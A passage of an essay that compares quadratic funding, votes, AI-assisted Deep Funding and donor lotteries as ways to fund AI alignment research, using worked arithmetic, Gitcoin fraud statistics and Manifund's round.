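A little concern for others is enough to quadruple the project's funding. With full altruists, the project gets 10,000 times the efficient amount, because each of them counts the benefit to all 100 people and the match then counts it again for each of the 100 donors. Without matching, they would have given the efficient amount. Buterin and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary giving works perfectly when people's interests fully coincide, and they call it a bit of a paradox that a rule meant to build communities works only where strong community ties are absent.

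The size of the error depends on how quickly returns diminish, and no real pool would pay out $100 million. When the pool is limited, the excess comes out of other projects' funding. Miller and colleagues describe a case where one project benefits two people and another benefits only one, but a crowd of sympathisers gives to the second project on that person's behalf. As the crowd grows, nearly the whole pool goes to the project that helps fewer people.

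Most of the people who would benefit from alignment research will never take part in a funding round, and the donors' altruism won't reliably make up for their absence. If every donor gives full weight to everyone in the world, the round counts the world's benefit once for each donor, or 500 times in a round with 500 donors. The total would be correct only if each donor gave others a weight of one divided by the number of donors, and donors have no reason to do that.

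Donors might avoid the excess by treating the pool's money as a cost. Buterin and colleagues assume that donors don't care about the sponsor's wealth, but alignment donors often should, because the sponsor would probably have spent the money on other AI safety work. In the worked example, a full altruist who takes this into account would stop at $10,000. But a group of such altruists agrees on its goal and has no free riding for the match to correct. They may still disagree about which research will work.

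### Adding up what donors believe

Buterin and colleagues recommend the rule for charity. They mention effective altruism and suggest that quadratic funding suits areas where randomised trials and other precise measurements can't direct the money. Alignment research is such an area. However, the theorem takes each donor's valuation as given and adds them all up. This is reasonable for software that donors use every day, since they know best what it is worth to them. A donor's valuation of an alignment project depends mostly on whether they believe the research will succeed, and the theorem treats true and false beliefs alike.

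The rule averages out independent mistakes but not shared ones. If each of the 100 people in the worked example misjudges the project's value by about 50 percent, some too high and others too low, the errors mostly cancel and the project's funding is typically within about 10 percent of the efficient amount, $10,000. If they all think the project is twice as valuable as it is, it gets four times the efficient amount.

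The rule is bad at giving weight to a few people who know more. Suppose one donor has seen unpublished results showing that a neglected project is very promising. If she alone gives it $100, it gets no match. She would need to give $10,000 to do as much for it as 100 people giving $1 each can do for a project they have merely heard of. If she also knows that one of the popular projects has failed and withholds her $1, its funding falls only from $10,000 to $9,801.

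Buterin and colleagues consider allowing negative gifts, which subtract from the sum of the roots. This could be useful in alignment, where some grants may do harm. But if the informed donor gave $1 against the popular project, its funding would fall only to $9,604, and she would have to give $9,801 to cancel the other 99 gifts. Negative gifts also let people reduce funding for projects they merely dislike.

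The match also gives small donors little reason to become better informed. The 101st person to give $1 adds $201 to the project's funding, but few people would spend weeks evaluating a research group to direct $201. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight people who manage rounds on Gitcoin. Six thought quadratic funding favoured the most popular projects too much, and several called it a "popularity contest".

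Copying makes this worse. Pasquini proves that, for given donor budgets, the required match is largest when everyone divides their money between projects in the same proportions. In a round where 200 people give $1 each, 100 might follow a well-known researcher's recommendation and give to the same project, while the other 100 do their own research and end up spread evenly over ten projects. The recommended project would qualify for a match of $9,900 and each of the others for $90. If the organisers scaled the matches down to fit the pool, the recommended project would get 92 percent of it, compared with half under ordinary one-to-one matching. Yet its 100 donors contributed only one person's judgment between them, while the other 100 contributed up to 100 separate judgments.

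This could easily happen in a field as small as alignment, where a few people have a lot of influence. The copying need not be deliberate or complete. A hundred donors who share many of their errors may provide no more information than a few independent ones, but the formula still counts them as 100, just as it would count one person with 100 false accounts.

### When breadth of support is evidence

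Defenders of quadratic funding reply that broad support is a sign of quality. Gitcoin's *quadratic funding* argues that small committees and ordinary crowdfunding both tend to miss projects that serve many people but have no wealthy patrons. A hundred people who each give their own money have at least shown that they care, and so many people seem unlikely to give to something useless.

The argument is strongest when donors have separate, first-hand experience of what they are supporting. If 100 researchers in different places each pay towards a software library they use for examining AI models, they have in effect tested it 100 times. Former students who support a training course might also have tested it in this way, although they could not easily tell whether they would have done as well without it. Few donors have such experience of a new theoretical approach to alignment, and those who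 do are likely to be colleagues of the people who proposed it.

The donors must also be independent. Gitcoin's *wtf is cluster matching qf* describes quadratic funding as an attempt to reward agreement among independent people, but acknowledges that real donors may be only partly independent, for instance if they work for the same company. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, proposed rules that favour support from different kinds of people, and thought such rules might also help in working out what is true. Gitcoin has adopted a rule of this type. It sorts donors into groups and compares the groups in pairs, and a project's match grows only if it has gifts from members of both groups in a pair.

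This should reduce the reward for copying, but how well it works depends on how the organisers define the groups. Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it grouped them by the projects they gave to. One round manager whom Miller and colleagues interviewed pointed out that donors who watch the same projects deliver results over several rounds, and separately conclude that these are the best ones, lose matching money because their gifts look alike. Organisers can't tell from gifts alone whether donors copied one another or reached the same conclusion independently. In alignment research, an organiser could perhaps group donors by employer or school of thought, at the risk of rewarding a project for pleasing every camp.

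Even fully independent support would not justify a match that grows with the square of the number of donors. In the jury example, a majority of 101 voters was only somewhat more reliable than a majority of 11, but going from 11 donors to 101, at $1 each, raises the match from $110 to $10,100. The theorem justifies such a steep rise when every additional donor is another person who benefits. If additional donors only provide more evidence that a project is good, each one should raise the sponsor's confidence by less than the last. Freitas similarly argues that agreement among experts might justify giving a project more money, but not at the rate the formula sets. Experts who advise a grantmaker also don't usually spend their own money, so they don't face the cost that is supposed to keep donors honest about how much they value a project. A commenter on his essay suggested giving each expert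 a pot of money to keep or to spend on projects with a quadratic match. This would bring back the cost, but it would give the most selfless experts the most influence, whether or not they were the best informed. Freitas thinks grantmakers who want to combine expert opinions would do better with a voting method.

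## How is quadratic funding gamed, and what have its rounds shown?

Quadratic funding rewards broad support, but its formula treats each account as a separate donor. If a donor gives a project $100 from one account, the project receives $100 and no match. If she splits the $100 between ten accounts that give $10 each, the project receives (10 × √10)² = $1,000, of which the matching pool pays $900. Splitting a gift this way is called a Sybil attack, and an equal split between n accounts draws a match of n − 1 times the gift. If the attacker also runs the project, the $100 comes back to her, so the attack takes little more than the effort of setting up the accounts.

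When the pool is fixed, the attacker takes money from other projects. Suppose ten honest projects each have 30 donors who give $10 apiece, and a pool of $10,000 gives each project a match of $1,000. An attacker then enters a fake project and gives it $300 by donating $1 from each of 300 accounts. She gets $5,076 of the pool, and each honest project's match falls to $492, although its donors also gave $300 in total.

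*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) calculated how the same trick would affect votes at five cryptocurrency organisations whose members vote with the tokens they own. At one of them, Uniswap, an attacker would need tokens worth about $300 million to equal the honest votes if every token counted equally. If votes grew with the square root of a member's tokens, $74,900 spread over many accounts would be enough, while the same sum in a single account would provide only 0.4 percent of the votes needed. The calculation covers votes rather than grants and assumes that honest members would not react, but the square root creates the same weakness in both.

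### Collusion between real people

The project also receives $1,000 if the ten accounts belong to ten real people who each agree to give $10. They might be friends of the applicant, or the applicant might have given them the money. An organiser who confirms that all ten people exist will still pay out $900, even though the donations may reflect only one person's preference.

Such agreements can break down. Pasquini analyses two project leaders who have $100 each and agree to put half into their own project and half into the other's. With an unlimited matching pool, each project gets $200, so each leader gains $100. If one of them secretly puts all her money into her own project, she gains $191 and the other loses $50. In a single round, both have a reason to cheat. But Gitcoin held rounds every two or three months, and a leader who cheated could expect no help in the next one. Pasquini proves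 that the agreement can hold when nobody knows which round will be the last.

Larger colluding groups can survive many members breaking the agreement. If 25 leaders agree to spread their money over all 25 projects, a leader who keeps to the agreement still profits when only 20 percent of the group does so. That threshold rises to 60 percent if the matching pool covers only a twentieth of the full matches. In the two 2020 rounds that Pasquini studied, at least a fifth of the gifts from project teams to other teams' projects brought a gift in return. This could be collusion, but people who build related software may also admire each other's work. Alignment researchers who supported each other's projects would produce the same pattern.

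Outsiders can also buy support. The *GR14 Governance Brief*, a report by Gitcoin's fraud-detection team on its fourteenth round, describes one project that gave donors digital badges and another that offered them a special role in its chat group. It also describes people paying influencers to announce that a project would probably give free tokens to its donors. In 2025 Gitcoin ran a round on privacy technology with MACI, a system that keeps choices secret so that nobody can prove to a buyer how they voted. Gitcoin credits MACI with preventing bribery, though it is hard to know whether anyone would have tried it. Secrecy also doesn't stop people who share a goal from coordinating without payment.

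Buterin and colleagues propose auditing small groups that give large amounts, with fines much larger than the fraud. They consider collusion perhaps the greatest challenge for quadratic funding because it is so hard to discourage without also discouraging community.

### Checking identities

One defence is to give each account a weight w between 0 and 1, depending on how sure the organiser is that it belongs to a separate person. In a simple version, the match for a pair of donors who give cᵢ and cⱼ becomes

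wᵢwⱼ × 2√(cᵢcⱼ)

If the attacker's ten accounts each have a weight of 0.5, they draw $225 instead of $900. She can still draw $900 by splitting her $100 among 37 such accounts, so low weights only prevent this if additional accounts are expensive to create.

In Gitcoin's version, a gift had between 50 and 150 percent of its normal effect on the match, depending on which outside accounts, such as Google or GitHub, the donor had verified. In October 2025, the donation platform Giveth ran two later rounds for Gitcoin. Its *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) explains that donors below a certain identity score drew no match. Gifts under $1 also drew no match, which limits how finely an attacker can split her money.

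These checks take up honest donors' time and reduce their privacy. Gitcoin's fraud team described a hypothetical round with 100 accounts, 20 of them fake, where strict checks leave only 20 people with full influence and another 20 with some. Software that looks for suspicious behaviour might instead flag 15 accounts, two of them wrongly, which would leave 85 in the round, including seven fakes. The team ran such software itself, so it was not a neutral source.

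Identity checks should be fairly easy in alignment research, because many donors know each other and an organiser could ask for someone to vouch for each newcomer. The checks would be most likely to deter people with a reason to hide their giving, such as AI company employees who support research critical of their employer.

### Limiting what each pair can draw

Vitalik Buterin proposed a limit on the match for each pair of donors in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*. It treats frequent agreement between two donors as a sign that they are coordinating. For each pair, let T be the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over all the projects in the round, and let M be an amount that the organiser chooses. The match for the pair's gifts to a project is then

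M / (M + T) × 2√(cᵢcⱼ)

The fraction shrinks as two donors give more to the same projects, which keeps the pair's total match over the whole round below 2M. With M = $1, the attacker's ten accounts draw $82 instead of $900. The accounts form 45 pairs, so they could never draw more than $90, even if each gave a million dollars.

But an attacker can always create more pairs. If she splits her $100 between 100 accounts, they form 4,950 pairs that each draw $1, so she gets $4,950. This rule therefore still needs identity checks. In a 2023 paper, Miller and colleagues found that the rule did not meet their technical definition of resistance to collusion.

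The rule also costs honest donors with similar views a lot of matching money. With M = $1, two donors who each give $1 to the same project draw a match of $1. If they each give $1 to each of ten projects, they draw only $1.82 in total, whereas ten different pairs, each funding one project, would draw $10. Many pairs of alignment donors would overlap this much, because they choose from a short list of organisations and often read the same recommendations.

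Buterin thinks this is mostly good, because close-knit groups already have ways to cooperate, such as social pressure, and so need the match less. That is partly true of alignment donors, who have shared funds and talk to each other often. But they may sometimes agree because they reached the same judgment independently.

A commenter on the proposal pointed out that two conspirators could each promote a different fake project to the public and never give to the same one. Buterin replied that probably no mechanism can tell a real public good from a fake one that has convinced the same number of people. His best idea was to refund donors some years later, and to refund them more if more people then think the project was worthwhile. A delayed refund might suit alignment research, where results take years, but somebody would still have to judge those results.

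### Discounting connected donors

Most Gitcoin rounds since late 2023 have used the rule from Miller and colleagues that compares groups of donors in pairs. For each pair, g and h, it adds this amount to a project's match:

√(A × B)

Here A is the weighted sum of gifts to the project from people in g but not in h, and B is the same sum for people in h but not in g. The rule counts each pair of groups twice, once in each order. Gitcoin defines each group as the donors to one project, so a donor's weight in a group is the share of her giving that went to that group's project.

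Ten fake accounts that give only to the attacker's project all belong to one group, so they draw no match. To draw one, they must look different from one another. If each gives $5 to the attacker's project and $5 to a second project that no other account supports, the match is $225, but half of the attacker's $100 goes to other people. If each account splits its second $5 among four such projects, the match is back to $900. This would take 40 different projects, and the larger of Giveth's two rounds had 48.

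Honest donors with the same tastes fare no better than fake ones. If ten people each give $5 to the same two alignment groups and nobody else gives to either, neither group gets any match. If the ten agreed on only one group and each gave their other $5 to a different group, the shared group would get a $225 match.

This happened to Recon, a software company, in one of Giveth's rounds. Recon ranked fifth by donations and thirteenth by number of donors, but only twenty-eighth by matching money. Giveth explained that only nine gifts, worth about $150, had met the conditions for matching, and that four came from people who gave to no other project. The formula treats such donors like an attacker's spare accounts, though these four may have been loyal users of Recon's software.

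An earlier version of the rule mathematically guaranteed that no group could draw too much matching money by giving more. It failed in practice because Gitcoin's groups overlapped so heavily that the rule shrank nearly every gift. The matches were almost equal, and people at Gitcoin worried that good projects were getting no more than bad ones. Miller and colleagues gave up the guarantee to fix this. Alignment donors would probably overlap even more than Gitcoin's did.

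How much alignment projects would lose depends on what else is in the round. Organisers scale the matches to fit the pool, so an equal discount on every project's match wouldn't change the payouts. In a round for alignment research alone, money would move from groups whose supporters think alike to groups with an unusual mix of supporters. In a round that also covered global health and animal welfare, alignment as a whole could lose money to causes whose donors have less in common.

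### How many donors were fake?

Gitcoin has published estimates of the share of fake donors in four rounds from 2021 and 2022. It based them on human reviews of random samples of accounts, which it also used to check its detection software.

| Round | Estimated share of fake donors | Margin of error | Share of donors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (2021) | 6.4% | 3.6% to 9.3% | 5.3% |
| 12 (2021) | 16.4% | 14.5% to 18.3% | 27.9% |
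| 13 (2022) | 14.1% | 12.8% to 15.4% | about 12% (implied) |
| 14 (2022) | 22.1% | 19.1% to 25.1% | 35.8% |

The share more than tripled in four rounds. Many of the people behind the additional fake accounts in Round 14 were hoping that projects would later send free tokens to their donors, so they gave small amounts from many accounts. They weren't seeking matching money, but their donations distort the match just as much as a deliberate attack on the pool.

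Fraud did little damage in Round 11. Bernardineli (2021), who wrote statistical reviews of Gitcoin's rounds, put the "fraud tax" at 0.61 percent of the funding. The term comes from an earlier round, when Gitcoin decided to cover the cost of fraud itself so that no project would get less than it expected. By Round 14, Gitcoin's fraud team calculated that its work had kept $879,000 from being misallocated.

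Flagging accounts also took influence away from honest donors. In Round 14, Gitcoin flagged 16,073 accounts but estimated that only 9,916 were fake. If the estimate is right, more than 6,000 of the roughly 35,000 genuine donors, over one in six, lost their effect on the match. Gitcoin's fraud team partly blamed a decision to cut human reviews from 12,000 in the previous round to 3,000, which saved at most $15,000.

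A small field could afford to check every donor. At $4.39 per review, the highest price Gitcoin paid, checking 500 donors would cost about $2,200. But people in a small community may be reluctant to report suspected manipulation. In a 2024 round for projects connected to the Ethereum Name Service, one project gathered about 6,000 of the round's 7,576 donors within 48 hours. According to a participant, several other applicants noticed but said nothing. Gitcoin removed the project within a day of this participant's complaint.

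### Where Gitcoin's money came from and where it went

Gitcoin (2026) says its grants programme has distributed more than $60 million, some of it by methods other than quadratic funding. The table's figures for its tiny first round, in 2019, come from *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury* (2026), an informal history that its author wrote with an AI model and called a best effort. The 2020 figures come from Buterin's *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*. The third row shows a 2025 round that combined quadratic funding with AI evaluation to fund environmental and community projects, described in Gitcoin's *GG23 — AI ImpactQF & Regen Coordination*. The last row combines Giveth's two rounds.

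| Round | Donors | Their gifts | Matching money | Match per dollar given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 2019 | 200 | $13,000 | $25,000 | $1.92 |
| Round 6, 2020 | 1,526 | $227,847 | $175,000 | $0.77 |
| Environmental round, 2025 | 579 | $10,817 | $90,000 | $8.32 |
| Giveth's two rounds, 2025 | about 1,300 | $36,657 | $300,000 | $8.18 |

In Round 6, donors provided more than half of the money that projects received. In Giveth's 2025 rounds, they provided 11 percent, and the average donor gave $28, compared with $149 in 2020. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 2025 rounds were narrower and had stricter rules, but the results fit Freitas's view that quadratic funding is mainly a way to spend a sponsor's money.

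A few projects have tended to take much of the match. In Round 12, Gitcoin capped each project at 2.5 percent of a $1 million pool. Ten of the 758 projects hit the cap, which freed $414,000 for the other 748. On these rough numbers, the ten would have taken about two-thirds of the pool without the cap.

In the larger of Giveth's rounds, ten projects reached the $10,000 cap and together took half of the $200,000 pool. They included Human Passport, an identity-checking service with about 604 donors, and DeVouch, a reputation tool with 29. The cap and the discount for connected donors had removed most of the original formula's reward for having many donors.

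### Did the rounds find good projects?

All eight round managers Miller and colleagues interviewed thought the rule for connected donors distributed money better than the original formula. Five said it showed more clearly which projects would benefit the community. Half also worried that people would have less reason to take part, since a small gift was no longer sure to bring a large match. Managers chose the new rule, or a blend of the two, in 32 of 38 rounds, which gave out about $4 million. One of the researchers worked part-time at Gitcoin while designing the rule.

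The same paper tests the rule in simulations, where it does at least as well as the original formula and better when donors care about each other. But the simulations have 25 donors, a single project and an unlimited pool, so they can't show how well either rule divides a limited pool among competing projects.

None of this measures whether the projects that received the most matching money achieved more than the others. One round's operator reported in 2025 that donors' choices agreed closely with experts' choices, which would be useful evidence if it came from someone who had not run the round. Pasquini's study is independent, but it covers how people gave, not what the money achieved.

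Gitcoin has since moved away from quadratic funding. In May 2025 it closed the business that made its grants software, which cost more to run than it earned (Gitcoin, 2025). Later that year it split its grants programme into six areas, only two of which used ordinary quadratic funding. MathildaDV (2026) announced in *Q1 2026 Budget Report* that the programme would end in the second quarter of 2026.

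*Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (2026), the same author's proposal for a replacement, argues that a general grants programme risks becoming irrelevant, but does not blame the formula. It suggests smaller campaigns for defensive technologies, with selected applicants and payments tied to milestones. An internal committee, a council of experts, or a vote combined with an expert filter would choose the projects, so the organisation that knows quadratic funding best is considering giving experts much more say.

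### Manifund's round and the evidence on AI safety

In 2024, Manifund ran a quadratic round called EA Community Choice, for which an anonymous donor put up $200,000. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and includes many alignment donors. Manifund gave people in the movement credits that they could only donate, with more credits for those who had contributed in more ways. Their donations determined how the matching money was split.

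Credits improve on the original rule by stopping rich donors from outweighing poor ones. But they also make giving free, so someone with $600 in credits only has to decide which projects to support. Credits also make fake accounts more profitable, because each one could collect free credits before drawing any match. Manifund tried to prevent fake accounts by monitoring sign-ups and making all donations public.

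*Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative* describes how one participant and his partner decided where to give his $600 in credits. The round had run out of credits before his partner could claim any. They examined most of the projects and published their notes, which is more research than theory would predict from people directing $600, though they may have been unusual. They spread the money widely and preferred concrete, well-planned projects to AI-related proposals. They disapproved of applicants who gave to themselves. They also thought the round had revealed a lot of untapped wisdom in the community.

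The matching payments listed on Manifund's *EA Community Choice* page include $2,566 for 80,000 Hours, $735 for a forecasting tool, and $96 for a project to test messages about reducing existential risk from AI. The money probably made little difference to 80,000 Hours, which was already well known and had a very large funder. The $96 would not pay a researcher for a day, and the project it went to was about communication, not alignment research.

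Before its round, Manifund said it had chosen the quadratic funding rule because it was theoretically optimal. It admitted being partial to elegant theory and was open to changing the mechanism if it held another round. However, the theory's assumptions fit alignment donors poorly, and there is almost no practical evidence to use instead. No quadratic round seems to have been devoted to alignment research. Gitcoin is starting to focus on the effects of AI, but mainly on job losses and the concentration of power. So far, a supporter there has only suggested quadratic funding for people worried about AI taking jobs.

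### Votes and AI models as alternatives

The Effective Altruism Forum's donation elections are simpler. Donors pay into a common fund, forum members vote on a list of charities, and the leading charities share the money. Each member's vote counts the same, however much she gave. Fake accounts are still a problem, but a smaller one than under quadratic funding. Ten accounts have ten times the influence of one, whereas under quadratic funding a project with ten $10 donors gets a hundred times as much as a project with one. Voting also doesn't penalize people for agreeing with each other. But members still have little reason to investigate the charities, and the best-informed members' votes count no more than anyone else's.

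Deep Funding tries to divide money among many projects using a small number of careful human judgments. *Deep Funding* describes a version in which people submit AI models that give each of up to 128 software projects a weight, its share of the money, with the weights adding up to one. Human judges examine only some of the projects, mainly those whose weights swing widely or show signs of manipulation, and their verdicts can override the models'. In earlier rounds, the models that came closest to the judges' verdicts won prizes. In the newer design, participants also stake money on their models. A larger stake gives a model more influence, but its owner loses money if the model is wrong.

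This removes the advantage of having many accounts, because models with no money behind them have no effect. Someone who staked a large sum to favour her own project would risk losing the money if the judges looked at that project. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* argues that committees can't cope with large numbers of applicants, and compares a good funding mechanism to an election whose losers accept the result.

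Acceptance is not enough for alignment research, because donors also need the judges to be right. Judges of software can check which programs depend on which others, but judges of alignment research often disagree about what would count as success. A model that predicts their judgments perfectly will copy any mistake they share. The number of applicants is also less of an obstacle in this field, since people could examine even all 115 grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round recommended in 2026.

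## Why would donors stake their gifts in a lottery?

Quadratic funding and votes combine many people's opinions but give each small donor little reason to form a good one. A donor lottery instead lets one donor, chosen at random, allocate the whole pot. This differs from the partial lotteries that some research funders hold, which choose among applicants' projects.

Carl Shulman, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, had argued that small donors could gain from betting their gifts for a chance at a larger sum, but arranging such a bet alone takes too much effort. In *Creating a donor-advised fund lottery* (2016), he therefore proposed that one organiser with a donor-advised fund could run the bet for everyone.

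### How a draw works

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, hosted the first lottery in January 2017 and published its terms in *Donor lottery details*. Eighteen people gave a total of $45,650. Christiano divided the whole numbers from 0 to 16¹⁰ − 1 (about 1.1 trillion numbers) among the donors in proportion to their gifts. Tim Telleen-Lawton gave $5,050, so he received the lowest 11 percent of the numbers, from 0 to about 121.6 billion.

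The winning number came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes a new random number every minute. The first ten digits of its number for noon on 15 January, read in base 16, came to about 55.7 billion, so Telleen-Lawton won. No entrant could have predicted or influenced the number. Christiano had arranged to post a hash of the terms beforehand, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the text, so he could not have rearranged the ranges after the draw without people noticing.

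Christiano had planned to offer $100,000 regardless of how much people gave, but he cut the pot to the sum of the gifts, which guaranteed a winner and removed his own risk. Later lotteries fixed the pot in advance. *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery* (2017) explains that a large donor, called the backstop, took all the unclaimed tickets.

The charity Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, ran the last of these. *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno, 2024) announced a pot of $200,000, and 21 donors gave $108,578. Together they had a 54 percent chance of winning. One of them did win, so the backstop supplied the remaining $91,422. If none of them had won, which had a 46 percent chance, their $108,578 would have gone to the backstop. The two amounts cancel out on average, since each multiplied by its probability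 is about $49,600.

Legally, an entry is an ordinary donation to the charity that runs the lottery, and the winner only recommends grants. EA Funds, a group of expert-run funds then part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), ran the lottery for several years, and CEA had the final say on grants. In the comments on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season*, EA Funds' case for the 2020/21 round, an organiser recalled firm refusals only for partisan political organisations. Such limits rule out some campaigning on AI policy but hardly any alignment research.

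A donor who gives g to a pot of P wins with probability g/P, so the sum she can expect to direct is

(g/P) × P = g

A donor who puts $5,000 into a $500,000 pot has a 1% chance of directing all of it, so on average she directs the $5,000 she put in.

### What the winner's research is worth

If the expected sum stays the same, the gain must come from spending it better. Suppose 50 hours of research would cost a donor $2,500 worth of her time and make her gift 20 percent more valuable. On a gift of $5,000, the research would add only $1,000 of value, so she is right to skip it. On $500,000, it would add $100,000, or $97,500 after subtracting her time. A 1 percent chance of winning is therefore worth $975 to her.

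The next table repeats the calculation for other gifts. The second column assumes that a donor who gives alone does the research only if its benefit outweighs the effort.

| Gift | Net gain from giving alone | Expected net gain from a $500,000 lottery | Advantage of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0 | $195 | $195 |
| $5,000 | $0 | $975 | $975 |
| $12,500 | $0 | $2,438 | $2,438 |
| $50,000 | $7,500 | $9,750 | $2,250 |
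| $250,000 | $47,500 | $48,750 | $1,250 |

The lottery's advantage is largest for a gift of $12,500, the point at which research becomes worth doing. A donor giving more would do the research anyway, so the lottery's only benefit to her is that she can skip it if she loses.

On these numbers, a lottery offers almost nothing to Anthropic's employees, whose pledges average roughly $9 million each. It could matter to them if researching grants well at that scale meant hiring staff. If a team cost $1 million and again made the money 20 percent more valuable, a donor with $9 million would gain $800,000 by hiring her own team. In a $90 million lottery with nine others like her, she would gain $1.7 million on average. The ten donors could gain the same amount without risk by sharing one team's costs and advice, but they would then have to agree on whom to hire and whether to believe the team. A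 lottery avoids the need for that agreement.

Fifty hours is a reasonable estimate of the time an individual winner would spend deciding where to give. Adam Gleave won a $100,000 pot in January 2018 and described his decision in *2017 donor lottery report* (2018). He spent about 45 hours on the decision, according to *Should donor lottery winners write reports?*, a forum post from around the same time.

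The 20 percent is a guess. EA Funds used an example in which research doubles the value of the gift, but a footnote suggested a gain closer to 25 percent for someone who only finds a better organisation in the same field. On a $500,000 pot, research that costs $2,500 pays for itself if it makes the money half a percent more valuable. That is a small gain, but a winner in alignment might not achieve it. Even NIH's expert panels could barely tell strong projects apart, and an amateur swayed by an impressive but irrelevant result could make a worse choice than her first guess.

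A large pot also gives the winner more options. A donor with $1,000 can usually only add to an existing charity's budget, while a winner with $100,000 can start a new organisation or pay for research that would not otherwise happen.

### What happens to everyone else's knowledge

A lottery gives one person a reason to investigate, and it draws on what the other donors know only if the winner asks them. The entrants in the first lottery included Jacob Steinhardt and Rohin Shah, who have both become well-known AI safety researchers. The rules did not require the winner, Telleen-Lawton, to consult either of them.

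Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the donors know before anyone does research. In the earlier example, one person who investigated properly was more reliable than a majority of 101 people who skimmed the descriptions, so it would be better to draw one of the 101 to investigate. But if each of the 101 were already right 60 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, their majority would almost always be right, and handing the decision to one of them would lose most of what the group knew.

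The draw also favours wealthier donors over more knowledgeable ones. An alignment researcher who puts $500 into a $500,000 pot has a one in a thousand chance of winning.

A lottery still gives unusual ideas a fair chance, because other donors cannot outvote their supporters or dilute a high score by averaging it with lower ones. If the donors who favour a neglected approach put in 5 percent of the pot, they have a 5 percent chance of spending the whole pot on that approach.

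Winners may also know things they cannot explain in public, such as how reliable a former colleague is. Commenters on *Should donor lottery winners write reports?* disagreed about how valuable this knowledge is. One thought winners could have perhaps two to ten times as much impact by backing new, small and risky projects that institutions avoid, but that the expectation of a public report would push them towards respectable choices. Another doubted that the typical entrant has any useful private knowledge, and added that having to explain a grant also discourages grants that have no good reason behind them.

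The post's author had estimated with a rough model that the benefits of reports were about 300 times their costs, mostly because other donors could use the research, but became unsure after Denise Melchin warned in a comment that readers might trust a winner's judgment because of the size of the pot. People who give large sums have usually had practice, but winning a lottery doesn't give a donor any more experience. EA Funds never required reports, so other donors may learn nothing from a winner's 50 hours of work.

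### Entering the lottery or giving to an expert fund

EA Funds recommended the lottery to most small donors even though it could have asked them to give to its own funds. It argued that a winner who finds nothing better can give the whole pot to one of those funds. Entering would then be at least as good as giving to that fund directly, with a chance to do better.

A critic in the comments doubted that people would behave this way. The critic argued that winners might feel that giving the money to a fund wasted their win or admitted that they could not choose well, so they might pick their own projects even when experts would have chosen better. A defender of the lottery replied that they would change their mind if the lottery had a poor record compared with EA Funds, but that a larger experiment should come first. Winners could stay anonymous to avoid social pressure, and EA Funds offered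 to introduce them to experienced grantmakers.

In the worked example, if the fund's grants are already worth 20 percent more than the donor's first guess, giving it $5,000 gains $1,000 with no research, slightly more than the $975 from entering the lottery. Entering is better only if a winner could, on average, improve on the fund's use of $500,000 by more than the $2,500 cost of research. Fund managers evaluate grants regularly and see far more proposals than a winner would. A winner might still choose better grants than they do if she knows of a project they have missed or correctly disagrees with them about how AI will develop.

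A donor who already knows of a promising project that nobody else is likely to fund should not enter the lottery. One commenter, who otherwise supported it, said such donors should pay for the project themselves because their experiments give the community more variety. This may apply to some alignment researchers who have a little money and know their colleagues' work well.

### Variance, other people's values and the donors who lose

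A lottery makes outcomes less predictable, which matters when extra money quickly becomes less useful. This hardly matters for alignment as a whole, since $500,000 is less than a tenth of a percent of what the funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025. But suppose a small research group depends on five donors who each give $10,000, and all five enter a lottery instead. The group will probably get nothing that year, and if one of the donors wins, it may get more than it can use.

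Many people worry about who else is in the lottery. Suppose ten donors put in $10,000 each, with no backstop, and one of them thinks the other nine have terrible judgment. She has a 90 percent chance of losing $10,000 to their causes and a 10 percent chance of directing $90,000 of their money to her own. Her expected loss and expected gain are both $9,000, so on average she moves no money towards causes she thinks are bad.

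A lottery like this one has a small drawback, which is that a donor's entry makes the pot larger for everyone, including anyone who would use it to do harm. If larger sums are more effective per dollar, a larger pot helps that person too. Shulman explained in the comments on *Should donor lottery winners write reports?* that a backstop solves this problem, because the size of the pot and everyone else's chances then stay the same whether or not the donor enters.

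The winner of a donor lottery may have no particular skill at choosing where to give. But without the lottery, the same people would have decided after an hour or so of reading. The lottery therefore only has to lead the winner to a better decision than she would usually make, unless she would otherwise have left the choice to experts.

The effect on the losers is harder to dismiss, because losing gives donors a reason to stop thinking about where to give. This applied to 20 of the 21 donors in the 2024 lottery. The winner had a reason to think harder, but the critic of EA Funds expected only a bit more depth from that one person and less thought from many others. The few donors who would have written the most useful analyses were also likely to lose.

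EA Funds suggested that people keep giving some of their money directly, to stay involved. The critic thought they would give this money on a whim. The lottery's defender also argued that if half of the donations to EA Funds went through lotteries, there would be 10 to 200 winners, who could look into many different projects in depth. But no year had more than three draws. The loss may still have been small because, as another commenter pointed out, many small donors give to well-established charities without much research.

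Some thoughtful people choose not to enter. One commenter understood the arithmetic but did not want the responsibility of spending other people's money in ways they might disagree with.

### Why cheating gains so little

Fake accounts don't improve a donor's odds in a donor lottery. A donor who puts $5,000 into a $500,000 pot from one account has a 1 percent chance of winning. If she instead gives $500 from each of ten accounts, each has a 0.1 percent chance, for the same total of 1 percent. Under quadratic funding, by contrast, splitting $100 across ten accounts can draw $900 from the matching pool.

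Donors also gain almost nothing by colluding. If two donors give equal amounts and agree to share a win, each is twice as likely to have money to direct but gets half as much, so neither can expect to direct more than she put in. They can save some research by working together, which harms nobody.

A winner could still favour her friends or her employer. EA Funds had no rule against granting the pot to the winner's employer, though it said it would most likely not let winners fund themselves. But on average a donor could divert only as much as she gave, and she could have given that to her employer without a lottery.

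Donor lotteries also have weaknesses unrelated to the odds. Once people know who has won $500,000, they have a strong reason to lobby that person. Keeping the winner anonymous prevents this, but it also prevents other donors from checking for conflicts of interest. Entrants have to trust the organiser to follow the winner's recommendation, since no contract requires it. Winners can also take as long as they like to decide.

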